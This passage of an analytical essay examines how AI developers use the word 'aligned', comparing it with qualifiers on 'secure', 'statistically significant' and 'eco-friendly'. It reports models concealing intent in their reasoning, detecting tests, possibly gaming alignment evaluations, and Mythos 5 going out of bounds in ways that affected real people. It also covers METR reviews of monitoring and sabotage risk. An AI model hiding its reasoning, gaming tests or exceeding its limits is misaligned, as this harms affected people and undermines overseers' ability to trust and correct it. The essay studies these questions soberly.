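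A training error also weakened the evidence from Mythos Preview's chain of thought, its written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the training signal in about 8 per cent of the model's training episodes. Such training can teach a model to hide its intent. The card mentions an incident that might have affected the model's reasoning and refers readers to a separate risk report for details.

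That risk report concludes that Mythos Preview has no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, partly because the assessment would probably have detected a model coherently pursuing bad goals. In another post, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, questions whether the assessment would have detected such a model. The post doesn't treat this as an emergency, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

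### From the system card to the headlines

The claim changed as people repeated it, starting with Anthropic. In the risk report, released alongside the card, Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview "appears to be" its best-aligned model, without mentioning measurement. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), contains no alignment claim. It is mostly about cybersecurity and refers readers to the card for the model's "safety properties". The press therefore got the claim from the technical documents.

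*Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, uses "best-aligned" in its subheading and first sentence. It attributes the claim to the company but omits the qualifier "on essentially every dimension we can measure". It keeps the sentence about the greatest risk and explains at length how both claims could be true. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's alignment chapter, begins its quotation just after the same qualifier and then includes the sentence about risk.

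| | Limited to what Anthropic can measure? | Mentions the greater risk? |
|---|---|---|
| **System card** | Yes | Yes |
| **Risk report** | No, but "appears" | Mentions greater capability |
| **Project Glasswing** | No alignment claim | No alignment claim |
| **Transformer** | No | Yes |
| ***Section 4a*** | No | Yes |

Both retellings kept the more alarming caveat and dropped the duller one, probably because a model that is both the best-aligned and the riskiest makes a good story, though two examples can't establish a pattern. The dropped caveat distinguishes how a model behaves in tests from what it is like. Transformer's readers can get that distinction only from a later passage about models that can detect when someone is testing them. The article also changes the mountain guide analogy. Anthropic wrote that greater capability can more than cancel out greater caution, whereas Transformer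 wrote that the two cancel each other out, which would leave the risk unchanged.

Anthropic made the claim less precise in one later system card and more precise in another. In the card for Opus 4.8, it compares the new model with "our best-aligned model, Mythos Preview", which turns the claim into a label, although the sentence does refer to particular measures. In the card for Mythos 5, it begins the ranking with "In tests of its behavior", a clear improvement, and places the model slightly behind Mythos Preview. This also shows that a new model can rank below an older one, which isn't obvious when one model after another is called the "most aligned" so far, as Sonnet 4.5 was about six months before Mythos Preview.

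The qualifier informed readers and also protected Anthropic. In August 2026, UK AISI reported the runs in which Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's ranking remained true because it covered only Anthropic's tests.

### Were the warning signs trained away?

Nate Soares of MIRI, who co-wrote the institute's 2014 research agenda, objected to the word "aligned" itself. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* quotes an exchange between Soares and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had drafted some of the card's language. Soares said Anthropic could call the model its best-aligned only because it had superficially trained away the visible signs of strategic thinking about unwanted actions. He thought those signs were warnings and that researchers should have stopped to find their cause.

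This is based on Soares's prediction that training will produce complicated internal mechanisms that nobody understands. These mechanisms make a fairly weak system behave roughly as people want, but would lead it to pursue something strange once it became much more intelligent. On this view, better behaviour today is poor evidence about behaviour later, and Soares wouldn't call Mythos Preview even slightly aligned.

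The card supports part of his account. Anthropic adjusted the training several times with the bad behaviours in mind, and all the severe incidents came before some of its most effective changes. But their absence afterwards may be only weak evidence that training removed the cause. Suppose the severe behaviour would disappear from tests 95 per cent of the time if training had removed its cause, and 80 per cent of the time if training had only suppressed the symptoms. Someone who began with even odds between the two should then raise the probability that training removed the cause from 50 per cent to only about 54 per cent, or 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80).

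The gap between the two percentages could be wider, because Anthropic tried not to test the model on material from its training. Apart from the review of training itself, none of the assessments used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training, and many covered behaviour that training didn't directly target. A model that had merely learned to avoid certain situations would probably do worse on new ones. Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity and, in early versions, found signs of concealment that were absent from its written reasoning.

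Yudkowsky answers that a clever enough candidate also does well on new questions. He compares Mythos Preview to the cleverest candidate ever to sit the civil service examination in imperial China, who would write superb essays on Confucian ethics by predicting what the examiner wanted. He suggests that Anthropic could truthfully claim "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks" instead. This wording is more exact and would be true even if the model were only pleasing its examiners. But it is slightly too narrow for the card, since some of the evidence came from monitoring real work.

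Thomas agreed that people often use "aligned" in a slippery way, but thought the card had been fairly open that present methods wouldn't be good enough for a superintelligence. Its introduction does warn that these methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems. Soares then proposed a general disclaimer with three parts: nobody knows what goes on inside these models, complex internals govern their behaviour in ways nobody understands, and modest changes in a model's options or understanding might change its behaviour radically. Thomas said he agreed with these 50, 75 and 40 per cent respectively, and that he and Soares disagreed more about substance than communication.

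Without the word "aligned", Soares and Thomas would probably agree that the final model misbehaves less in tests than its predecessors, and still disagree about what this means for stronger models. Mowshowitz sides more with Soares but considers him too demanding. He points out that Anthropic was often careful to describe the model's behaviour as aligned rather than the model itself, though it was less careful elsewhere. He also thinks present-day alignment has some meaning and is quite useful in practice, even if it is nowhere near sufficient.

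### A target at every use

Soares wanted Anthropic to say less about the model's alignment, whereas the blog post *Aligned To Whom? Notes On A Two-Place Word* asks developers to say more. It distinguishes between alignment with a system's user, its developer, humanity and all sentient beings, any of which a bare "aligned" could mean. It asks speakers to state the target every time they use the word, and predicts that developers will refuse. An earlier forum post, *The self-unalignment problem*, had pointed out that what alignment means in practice depends on what the target is like, so naming "humanity" would still leave much of the meaning unspecified.

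The four questions have different answers for Mythos Preview. If someone asks it to find a way into a popular web browser, helping would serve the user. Whether it would serve Anthropic depends on who is asking, because Anthropic allows its partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Whether it would serve humanity depends on whether that person repairs the flaw or exploits it. Mowshowitz asks what reason there is to think the model would have recognised and refused a malicious group, since until then it had found such flaws only for people who went on to fix them. He discusses the reply that a sufficiently intelligent model can tell who has malicious intent. He gives this some weight but notes that attackers can split a task into innocent-looking pieces or deceive the person who types the request.

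The card's key alignment findings don't cover all sentient beings, since they include nothing about animals, although Soares and Fallenstein had worried about them in a 2014 footnote.

A good reply to the blog post's demand is that people who write and read system cards understand "aligned" to mean that a model behaves reliably well in situations somebody can test. The Mythos Preview card supports this reading by listing the behaviours it covers, from sycophancy to hiding dangerous capabilities. Most of these behaviours are bad for nearly everyone, and repeating a target at every use of "aligned" would make a 244-page document even harder to read. An expert who reads "best-aligned" in the alignment chapter is unlikely to think that Anthropic has solved the problem of human values.

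The reply works less well outside the card, because someone who sees "best-aligned" in a subheading hasn't read the list. Anthropic also doesn't keep strictly to the testable sense. The sentence after the main claim expresses a belief that the model has no significant coherent misaligned goals, which is about what the model is trying to do and so is closer to Christiano's definition. "Reliable behaviour" also doesn't settle whose wishes the model should follow when a user and Anthropic want different things. A reasonable compromise would be to define the word once in the card and to name the target in any sentence that people are likely to quote alone.

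The prediction about developers has mostly held so far. The rankings in the cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 specify some of the evidence, but neither names a target. However, the prediction's word "refuse" may be too strong for an omission.

### Why speakers may prefer the bare word

Eric Eisenberg, who studied communication in organisations, gave one explanation decades earlier. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), he argued that speakers don't always try to be clear and often have good reasons not to. If a university commits to "excellence", for example, its physicists, football coaches and accountants can all support that while picturing different things. Eisenberg called this "unified diversity". Ambiguity also makes it easier to change course and lets a speaker later deny a particular meaning.

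"Aligned" could work the same way for an AI company. Customers may take it to mean that the model will do what they ask, regulators that it won't help criminals, and worried researchers that it isn't scheming. "Aligned with Anthropic's constitution" would be more informative, but would also prompt each group to ask what the constitution says about them.

A word can also stay vague without anyone planning it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch asked people what they meant by "consciousness" and received many different answers, including introspection and the experience of pleasure and pain. Yet the people he asked could all agree that consciousness was valuable. In 2023 he called such a group a "conflationary alliance", because a word that conflates several things holds together people who want different ones. Clarifying the word threatens to break up the alliance, so its members have a reason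 to keep it vague.

The three ideals that Jha and colleagues found in the research literature would fit this description. People who want dependable products, people who want AI to be good for society and people who fear a takeover can all support "alignment research". If each group had to use its own term, it would also have to argue for its own funding and place at conferences. The shared term has drawbacks, but it also helps researchers who disagree about the future to keep reading each other's work and sometimes find methods that serve several aims.

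Eisenberg and Critch explain why a vague word might last, but neither theory is evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a writer may use "aligned" simply because colleagues do. The card's wording counts somewhat against a purely strategic explanation, because a company that wanted only the approval attached to "aligned" would be unlikely to add, almost immediately, that the model was probably its riskiest.

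### A claim that METR could split

Companies also have a reason to be specific. Outsiders can check a specific claim, so it is riskier to make if it is false, and people have more reason to believe it if it holds up. Anthropic has made such claims alongside its rankings. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models that Anthropic had deployed as of that summer. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. This conclusion specifies a harm, a level of risk and a date, without describing the models as "aligned".

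METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, reviewed that report, and Anthropic published the review with it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Opus 4.6 and promised to publish an update if changes to the public version affected METR's opinions. Nobody could review the claim "best-aligned" as closely, because it isn't clear which changes to the evidence would make it false.

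In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In its August Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July 2026, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Readers could tell from the ratings that Anthropic had become less confident, which was hard to tell from the rankings.

METR published its review of that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples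 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion while doubting some of the reasons for it because Anthropic had stated them separately. Anthropic's first numbered claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and METR's main reason for agreeing is roughly the same. METR's doubts are mostly about the claims on undetected misalignment and on safeguards that would limit the harm. Someone assessing the claim "best-aligned" can only agree or disagree with it, or object to the word, as Soares does.

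For the fairly light October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor changes to the wording and improved part of its methodology, but kept its conclusions. For a second review, in November, METR had extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether that affected the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

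These reviews made Anthropic's claims more informative, though not always more favorable, but they don't confirm that the models are aligned. If a model's risk is rated low mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a badly aligned model could receive the same rating, and the rating would have to change as models became more capable. The Mythos Preview card describes the reverse case, in which the better-aligned model is more dangerous.

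Even the specific claim is less exact than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written a month after the Risk Report, complains that companies still don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and good benchmark results may only mean that training taught a model to game the benchmarks. Two readers could also agree with Anthropic that the risk was "low" when one takes that to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and the other 1 in 100.

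## What happened when other words were given required qualifiers

Readers can disagree about what "low" means just as they do about "aligned", so a company can't decide what people will understand by its words, however carefully it chooses them. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Herman Cappelen claims in his 2018 book *Fixing Language* that we have "little or no control" over conceptual engineering and can't see clearly what we are doing while we take part in it.

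Cappelen's doubt comes from externalism, the theory that a word's meaning depends partly on things outside its speakers' heads, such as the history of its use and the nature of what people first applied it to. People in 1700 used "water" for H₂O, although nobody knew its composition. If a learned society had voted that year to use the word for any clear liquid, the vote wouldn't have changed what millions of other people were talking about. The society also couldn't have worked out how many of them had to follow its example before the meaning changed. In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen answers four critics of his account, but he thinks people should keep trying to improve their words.

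One reply is that externalism allows people to change a word's meaning collectively and over time. If enough of them use the word in a new way for long enough, they add to the history that fixes its meaning. Small groups with their own rules can do this fairly quickly, as astronomers did when they voted to redefine "planet".

Cappelen's argument hardly applies to a more modest aim, which is to require speakers to put extra words next to a word without changing what the word means. A shopkeeper who has to write "made from 80 per cent recycled paper" beside "green" doesn't need a theory of what "green" refers to. Whether such rules work is a question about institutions, and people have tried them on "secure", "significant" and "eco-friendly".

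### "Secure" and the Windows 2000 certificate

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A company that wants a certificate writes a *security target*, which identifies the exact version of the product, the threats it should resist, the conditions in which people will use it and the security functions it provides. The company can base this on a *protection profile*, a template for a type of product. Government customers often write these profiles. A laboratory then checks the product against the target, and a government body certifies the result.

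The certificate also includes an *evaluation assurance level*, from EAL1 to EAL7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a cryptography mailing list discussion, Shapiro (2002) agreed with another contributor that the level covers only assurance, while the profile describes what the product does. A door that keeps out toddlers and one that keeps out burglars could both earn EAL4 if the laboratory checked them equally thoroughly.

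A certificate is therefore an indexed claim whose parts closely match those of the claim form for "aligned". The functions are the standard, the conditions of use are part of the distribution, and the level describes the evidence. The certificate has no pass rate because the laboratory decides only whether the product meets its target.

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate. The evaluation used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency had published in 1999. The profile assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and a system that needed protection only from accidental or casual attempts to get round its security. It expressly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded outsiders, and it didn't fully cover malicious developers or administrators.

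The assumptions about networks were just as restrictive. According to a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), the profile covers networked systems only when every part of the network follows the same rules and is under one management. By 2002 most office computers were connected to the internet and so didn't meet that condition.

Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, became the certificate's best-known critic. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he accepted that the evaluation gave good reason to believe Windows 2000 met its requirements, but he argued that the requirements were inadequate. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course, repeats his plain-English translation of the profile: don't connect the computer to the internet, don't run email, install only software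 whose developer you trust completely, and expect no protection if one of your employees turns against you.

Shapiro also criticised the level, EAL4. According to the course, he thought it meant that a company had done a lot of paperwork about its development process, and that it revealed nothing about the software's quality. This is somewhat exaggerated, because evaluators do examine a sample of the source code and try to break in using fairly simple attacks. But he was right that the level doesn't measure how many flaws a product has. In the mailing-list discussion he also complained of "grade inflation". The profile describes the risk in its environment as "moderate", a word Shapiro called very unfortunate. He thought people in the Common Criteria community exaggerated the levels' effectiveness a little because they feared that assurance would otherwise look impossibly difficult.

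None of this made the certificate false. It was a true, precise claim about a computer that few customers had, and Microsoft advertised it widely. RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), an article for people who manage Microsoft systems, reports that the company "heavily touted" the certification, and asks what it means. The subject line of the mailing-list discussion was "Windows 2000 declared secure", which leaves out the profile, the level and the service pack. (Whoever wrote it may have been joking.)

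Sellers kept the level because it was short and looked like a grade. A reader of TaoSecurity's post quoted another company's boast of achieving "the highest level of EAL4+" certification possible, far stronger than other vendors' EAL4. The plus sign means that a product met some requirement beyond the standard package, but it doesn't specify which, and there are three levels above EAL4. Several years later, Microsoft again put the level in a title, *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+*, and described the evaluated product as supporting "a rich set of real world features, roles, and scenarios".

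Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, defended the system against some of this criticism and thought people often overstated what an evaluation level shows about a product's security. He also pointed out that protection profiles were optional and less popular than their designers had probably expected, since they take outsiders a lot of work to write. Without one, the company chooses the standard that the laboratory will test its product against. The standard is still written down, but a buyer comparing two products has to read two long documents that may have little in common.

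Certification enforced the qualifiers, since a company couldn't get a certificate without a security target. From July 2002, US policy required evaluated products for national security systems, so a company that omitted the target would have lost those customers. But companies seem to have faced no penalty for leaving the profile out of an advertisement. The specialists who bought software for the government could read the full documents, while most other people heard only "EAL4" or "secure".

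The American scheme later stopped awarding commercial products the assurance levels that people kept quoting, and began evaluating those products only against protection profiles it had approved. A company can no longer advertise a high level under the scheme, and has to meet a standard that it didn't choose alone.

### "Significant" and the adverb in front of it

In ordinary English, a significant difference is an important one. Statisticians add "statistically" to signal a different meaning. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if a particular statistical model is correct. That model usually includes the assumption that there is no real effect.

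The two meanings can come apart completely. Imagine two trials of blood-pressure drugs, in which patients' results vary with a standard deviation of 10 points:

| | Patients per group | Average improvement over placebo | p-value | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 20,000 | 0.5 points | Less than 0.000001 | Yes |
| **Drug B** | 20 | 5 points | About 0.12 | No |

Drug A almost certainly works but makes almost no difference to anyone's health. Drug B may work ten times as well, but its trial was too small to tell. Someone who hears that A had a "significant" effect and B didn't will probably ask for A.

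*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) was the American Statistical Association's first formal statement on the subject. Wasserstein and Lazar introduced it with a question that the statistician George Cobb had posed in 2014. Cobb asked why so many colleges teach p = 0.05, and answered that scientists and journal editors still use it. They still use it, he said, because they learned it at college. Wasserstein and Lazar describe this as a long-standing worry about circularity in science. It also illustrates Cappelen's point, because the convention can continue even if nobody involved thinks it is a good one.

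Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the statement's six principles. The first is that a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model, so the claim is relative to that model. Another is that a p-value doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect, as the example of the two drugs shows.

A p-value also isn't the probability that the hypothesis is true. If researchers test 1,000 ideas of which 100 are right, and their experiments detect 80 per cent of real effects, they will find 80 of them. They will also get about 45 false positives, because 5 per cent of the 900 wrong ideas will pass by chance. So 45 of the 125 statistically significant results (p below 0.05), or 36 per cent, will be wrong.

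The fourth principle, full reporting, adds an index that people rarely mention, the number of tests. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise has a 64 per cent chance of at least one statistically significant result (1 − 0.95^20). If they report only that result, the words "statistically significant" are accurate, but the reader has no way to know about the other 19 tests.

Ron Wasserstein, then the association's executive director, hoped the statement would steer research into a "post p<0.05 era", according to *ASA Releases Statement on P-values and Statistical Significance*. Three years later he had concluded that explaining the phrase wasn't enough. In a 2019 editorial in *The American Statistician*, Wasserstein, Allen Schirm and Nicole Lazar called on researchers to stop using "statistically significant" and variants such as "nonsignificant". They wanted researchers to keep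 reporting p-values as numbers, without sorting them into two categories.

In the same month, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane made a similar appeal in *Nature*, with more than 800 signatories. They cited an analysis of 791 articles in five journals, about half of which wrongly treated a non-significant result as showing no effect. Drug B's trial would be easy to misread this way.

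The opposition included statisticians who disliked bad uses of p-values just as much. John Ioannidis, known for his work on unreliable research, argued that removing the threshold would leave bias unchecked, because researchers could then present almost any result as support for what they already believed. With a rule fixed in advance, it is at least possible for an experiment to fail. The association's president also set up a task force, partly because people might mistake the editorial for official policy. In 2021, the task force stated that p-values and significance tests make conclusions more rigorous if researchers apply and interpret them properly.

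*Basic and Applied Social Psychology* had already tried a ban. Nuzzo (2020), in *ASA Statement on Statistical Significance & P-Values*, recalls an editorial in the journal that called the usual testing procedure invalid, and in 2015 the editors banned the procedure. Ronald Fricker and colleagues later examined the 31 articles the journal published in 2016. They found that several drew stronger conclusions than the data would have supported under the old test, and that readers mostly lacked the information to notice. This supports Ioannidis's worry and suggests that dropping a misleading word doesn't help much if people then report less than before. However, the evidence comes from one small journal whose editors also banned confidence intervals.

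It is hard to tell how much the calls changed the way scientists write, or whether the phrase is dying out. An earlier count by David Chavalarias and colleagues found p-values in 7.3 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 1990 and 15.6 per cent of those from 2014. Among the papers that reported p-values, 96 per cent had at least one below 0.05. There seems to be no comparable count for the years since 2019.

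It is clearer who could have enforced a change. The association can advise statisticians, but it can't reject a biologist's paper. Journal editors can, and in 2019 the *New England Journal of Medicine* tightened its rules on when authors may report p-values for secondary results, while keeping significance tests for the main ones. At most, a reviewer might ask an author who submits elsewhere to add "statistically" before "significant", and newspapers face no penalty for leaving it out.

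Unlike the Windows profile, the qualifier "statistically" often does reach the public, since it is only one word. But a reader who has never studied statistics may well take "statistically significant" to mean that the difference is important and that someone has proved it with statistics. Even experts can be misled. In experiments by McShane and David Gal, researchers read about a study in which one group of patients had lived longer than the other, and were asked which group had lived longer. Many more of them answered incorrectly when the p-value was above 0.05, although the question was only about the patients in the study and they had been given the averages.

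### "Eco-friendly" and the same medium

The European Union has gone further with environmental claims by making it illegal to use some words without a qualifier. According to the European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, three out of four products on the EU market carry a green claim, and more than half of these are vague, misleading or unfounded. Since 27 September 2026, national laws based on *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) have banned many of the vague claims. Clancy's *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (2026) calls the new rules more prescriptive than the old ones.

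The directive defines a *generic environmental claim* as one that a company makes in writing or speech, that isn't part of a sustainability label, and whose specification doesn't appear "in clear and prominent terms on the same medium". The medium could be the package, the advertising spot or the page of the online shop. "Eco-friendly", "green" and "gentle on the environment" are examples if they stand alone. A trader who makes a generic claim must be able to demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to the claim.

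There are therefore two ways to use "green" legally. The trader can add what it means, so that the claim is no longer generic. Or the trader can leave it bare and rely on a public standard, such as the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised national ecolabel like Germany's Blue Angel, or the top class under another EU law. The directive and its recitals give enough examples to show how this works:

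| Claim | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| "Climate-friendly packaging", with nothing added | Only with recognised excellent performance |
| "100 % of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" | Yes, if it is true and not otherwise misleading |
| "Energy efficient", for a product in the top EU energy class | Yes |
| "Biodegradable", based on an EU Ecolabel whose criteria for that product don't cover biodegradability | No |
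| "Sustainable", based only on environmental performance | No, because the word also covers social matters |
| "Climate neutral", because the company pays to offset emissions elsewhere | No |

The fourth row covers a trick that would also work with "aligned", which is to pass a test on one subject and advertise on another. A separate rule bans claims about a whole product that are true of only one part. A company can't print "made with recycled material" in a way that suggests the whole product is recycled if only the box is.

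The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) advises companies to put the specification next to the claim or within it, and generally to leave out the claim if the package has no room for the specification. Brand names count as claims if they are likely to make the average consumer think of an environmental benefit. A picture of leaves can't be a generic claim by itself because the definition requires words, but a picture combined with a word can be. French officials also stress that a generic claim has to be explicit, according to CosmeticOBS's *Claims in Directive (EU) 2024/825*.

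The Commission's document also shows how easily copying can change a precise definition. One answer quotes the definition with "or" in place of "and", so that a claim is generic if it isn't on a sustainability label *or* lacks a specification. The renewable-energy claim in the table would then be generic, because it isn't on a label. The next answer has the correct wording.

### Penalties and the first cases

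The directive adds the new practices to a list in the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices, and each country sets its own penalties for breaking that law. When several countries' authorities act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4 per cent of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

For many companies, the first cost was packaging. The new rules also cover products that were already in the shops, so a box printed in 2025 could become illegal on the shelf. A proposed resolution in a German parliamentary paper called for companies to have until 27 March 2027 to sell goods made before the end of March 2026, so that they wouldn't have to destroy stock. Austria included a clause that limits civil lawsuits over old stock, according to the law firm Schoenherr, and EU consumer authorities agreed on a common approach. These efforts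 suggest that people expected the rules to have an effect.

Early enforcement in Germany has come largely from Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental organisation that sues companies over misleading advertising. It announced in *DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing* that it would continue its spot checks under the new law. The organisation wrote the accounts of its cases itself, so they favour its side.

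The most relevant case concerns a potato dumpling dough that Unilever sold under its Pfanni brand with potatoes "from sustainable cultivation". A Hamburg court ruled in November 2026 that "sustainable" is vague and particularly likely to mislead, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Greenwashing bei Unilever gestoppt*. A company that uses the word this way must state which criteria the farming meets and how it ensures farmers meet them. The package stated neither, although the back had enough room. Unilever pointed to its principles for sustainable farming, but the court found that they weren't binding, so they did little to support the claim.

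In the terms used for "aligned", the court required a standard and evidence, both visible to the shopper. Unilever has to stop using the claim. But the case began before the new law applied, so German courts were already asking for qualifiers under the older rules on misleading advertising.

In December, Deutsche Umwelthilfe reported that a Düsseldorf court had stopped Vodafone from advertising that it was working towards "net-zero emissions" by 2040 without properly explaining what that meant and how it would get there. The organisation also demanded that the airline Swiss stop advertising "CO2-neutral" flights, which rely partly on offsets. Related rules cover promises about the future, like Vodafone's, and offsetting claims, like Swiss's, so neither case tests the ban on bare words like "green". Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Umweltlügen von Wirtschaftsverband gestoppt* reports action against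 ten more companies and utilities over sustainability promises for fossil fuels.

The organisation complains that public authorities aren't doing enough and that it has to check compliance itself. The complaint may be partly a fundraising message, but the weakness is real. If enforcement depends on whoever is willing to sue, the qualifier will be better enforced in countries with active consumer groups than in those without them.

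Gros (2026) argues in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies also have no clear way to prove their claims. The EU had planned a second law on how to substantiate environmental claims, but negotiations stalled in 2025. Companies now know that they must replace "green" with something specific, but they have much less guidance on how to measure it.

### Do shoppers read the small print?

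The EU's rules require the qualifier to be visible, whether or not anyone reads it. Authorities decide whether a claim misleads people by considering an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed and observant. The European Commission stresses that this isn't a statistical test, so a court can use its own judgment of what such a person would expect, without commissioning a survey. This makes enforcement much cheaper, but a court could approve a qualifier that hardly any real shopper notices.

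Before revising its green marketing guides in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed consumers about how they understood several claims. About 27 per cent took "green" or "eco-friendly" alone to mean that a product had no negative effect on the environment. Around half inferred specific benefits that the claim hadn't mentioned, such as recycled content. When a claim also named a specific benefit, fewer people inferred others, although some still did. So qualifiers can narrow what people believe, at least when they are asked about the claim in a survey.

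People are much less likely to read a qualifier if they have to look for it. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visits by about 48,000 households to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did left before they could have read much of it. A licence is longer and duller than a line on a box, so the figure can't be applied directly to dumpling boxes. But it is still a good reason for the same-medium rule, because most customers won't see a qualifier on another page.

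Neither study observed whether the claim "made with 30 per cent recycled plastic" changed what shoppers bought in a supermarket. That would be the most useful evidence about the EU's approach. The law is only a few weeks old, and the Commission doesn't have to report on how it has worked until September 2031.

### Where the comparison with "aligned" breaks down

The bodies that enforced the qualifiers on "secure" and "eco-friendly" could withhold something a company wanted, but no certifying body can do that for "aligned". METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with the company's cooperation, can embarrass a developer that makes a poor argument, but it can't take away the developer's right to call a model aligned. A laboratory that evaluates software under the Common Criteria is paid by the company it evaluates, but a government body has to approve the result.

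Alignment also has no agreed measure. Statisticians who argued about significance still calculated the same p-value from the same data and model, and a washing machine's energy class depends on a published test. Two competent people measuring a model's alignment might count obeyed instructions, flattering answers or attempts to leave a sandbox, and could rank the same two models in opposite orders without either making a mistake. The EU allows unqualified "eco-friendly" for products with its Ecolabel, but a regulator that wanted to allow unqualified "aligned" for excellent models would have no equivalent label to refer to.

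The pace of new releases makes certification harder still. Windows 2000 went on sale in February 2000 and received its certificate 32 months later, when its successor, Windows XP, had been out for a year. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months. An evaluation as long as that of Windows 2000 would certify a model that few people still used. Evaluators in 2002 could also assume that software would behave the same way after testing, because it didn't check whether it was being tested.

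The EU's rule on generic claims is simpler to enforce. A court can see whether a specification is on the package without knowing how to measure greenness, and it could check just as easily whether a developer had named a principal, a standard and a set of situations next to "aligned". The advice about small packages would also apply, so a developer should leave out the word if a headline has no room for the qualifiers.

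The EU's rules bind only companies that sell to consumers, so a journalist could still drop the qualifiers from a company's claim. The rules also exclude sales to other businesses, which are a large part of the AI market, and most sustainability reports for investors. They do apply if a company reuses material from such a report in an advertisement to consumers. A system card is arguably more like the report than the advertisement, so "best-aligned" would become much easier to regulate once it moved from the card to a subscription page.

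EU law may already partly cover that page. It bars companies from misleading consumers about a list of product characteristics, including "the results and material features of tests" carried out on the product. A consumer group could argue that "our best-aligned model" is a misleading report of test results. But the court would then have to decide what an average consumer understands by "aligned", with no Ecolabel, published test or settled usage to help it.

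A legislator could create a certifying body, but that body would first have to write something like a protection profile. The National Security Agency could write one for operating systems because it was a large customer and knew what it wanted to protect. A profile for the file assistant would have to specify whether the assistant obeys a user who wants files deleted immediately or a company that wants a second confirmation. Developers, their business customers, users and anyone else affected would each write that requirement differently, and a certificate based on any one version would still certify alignment with whoever wrote it.
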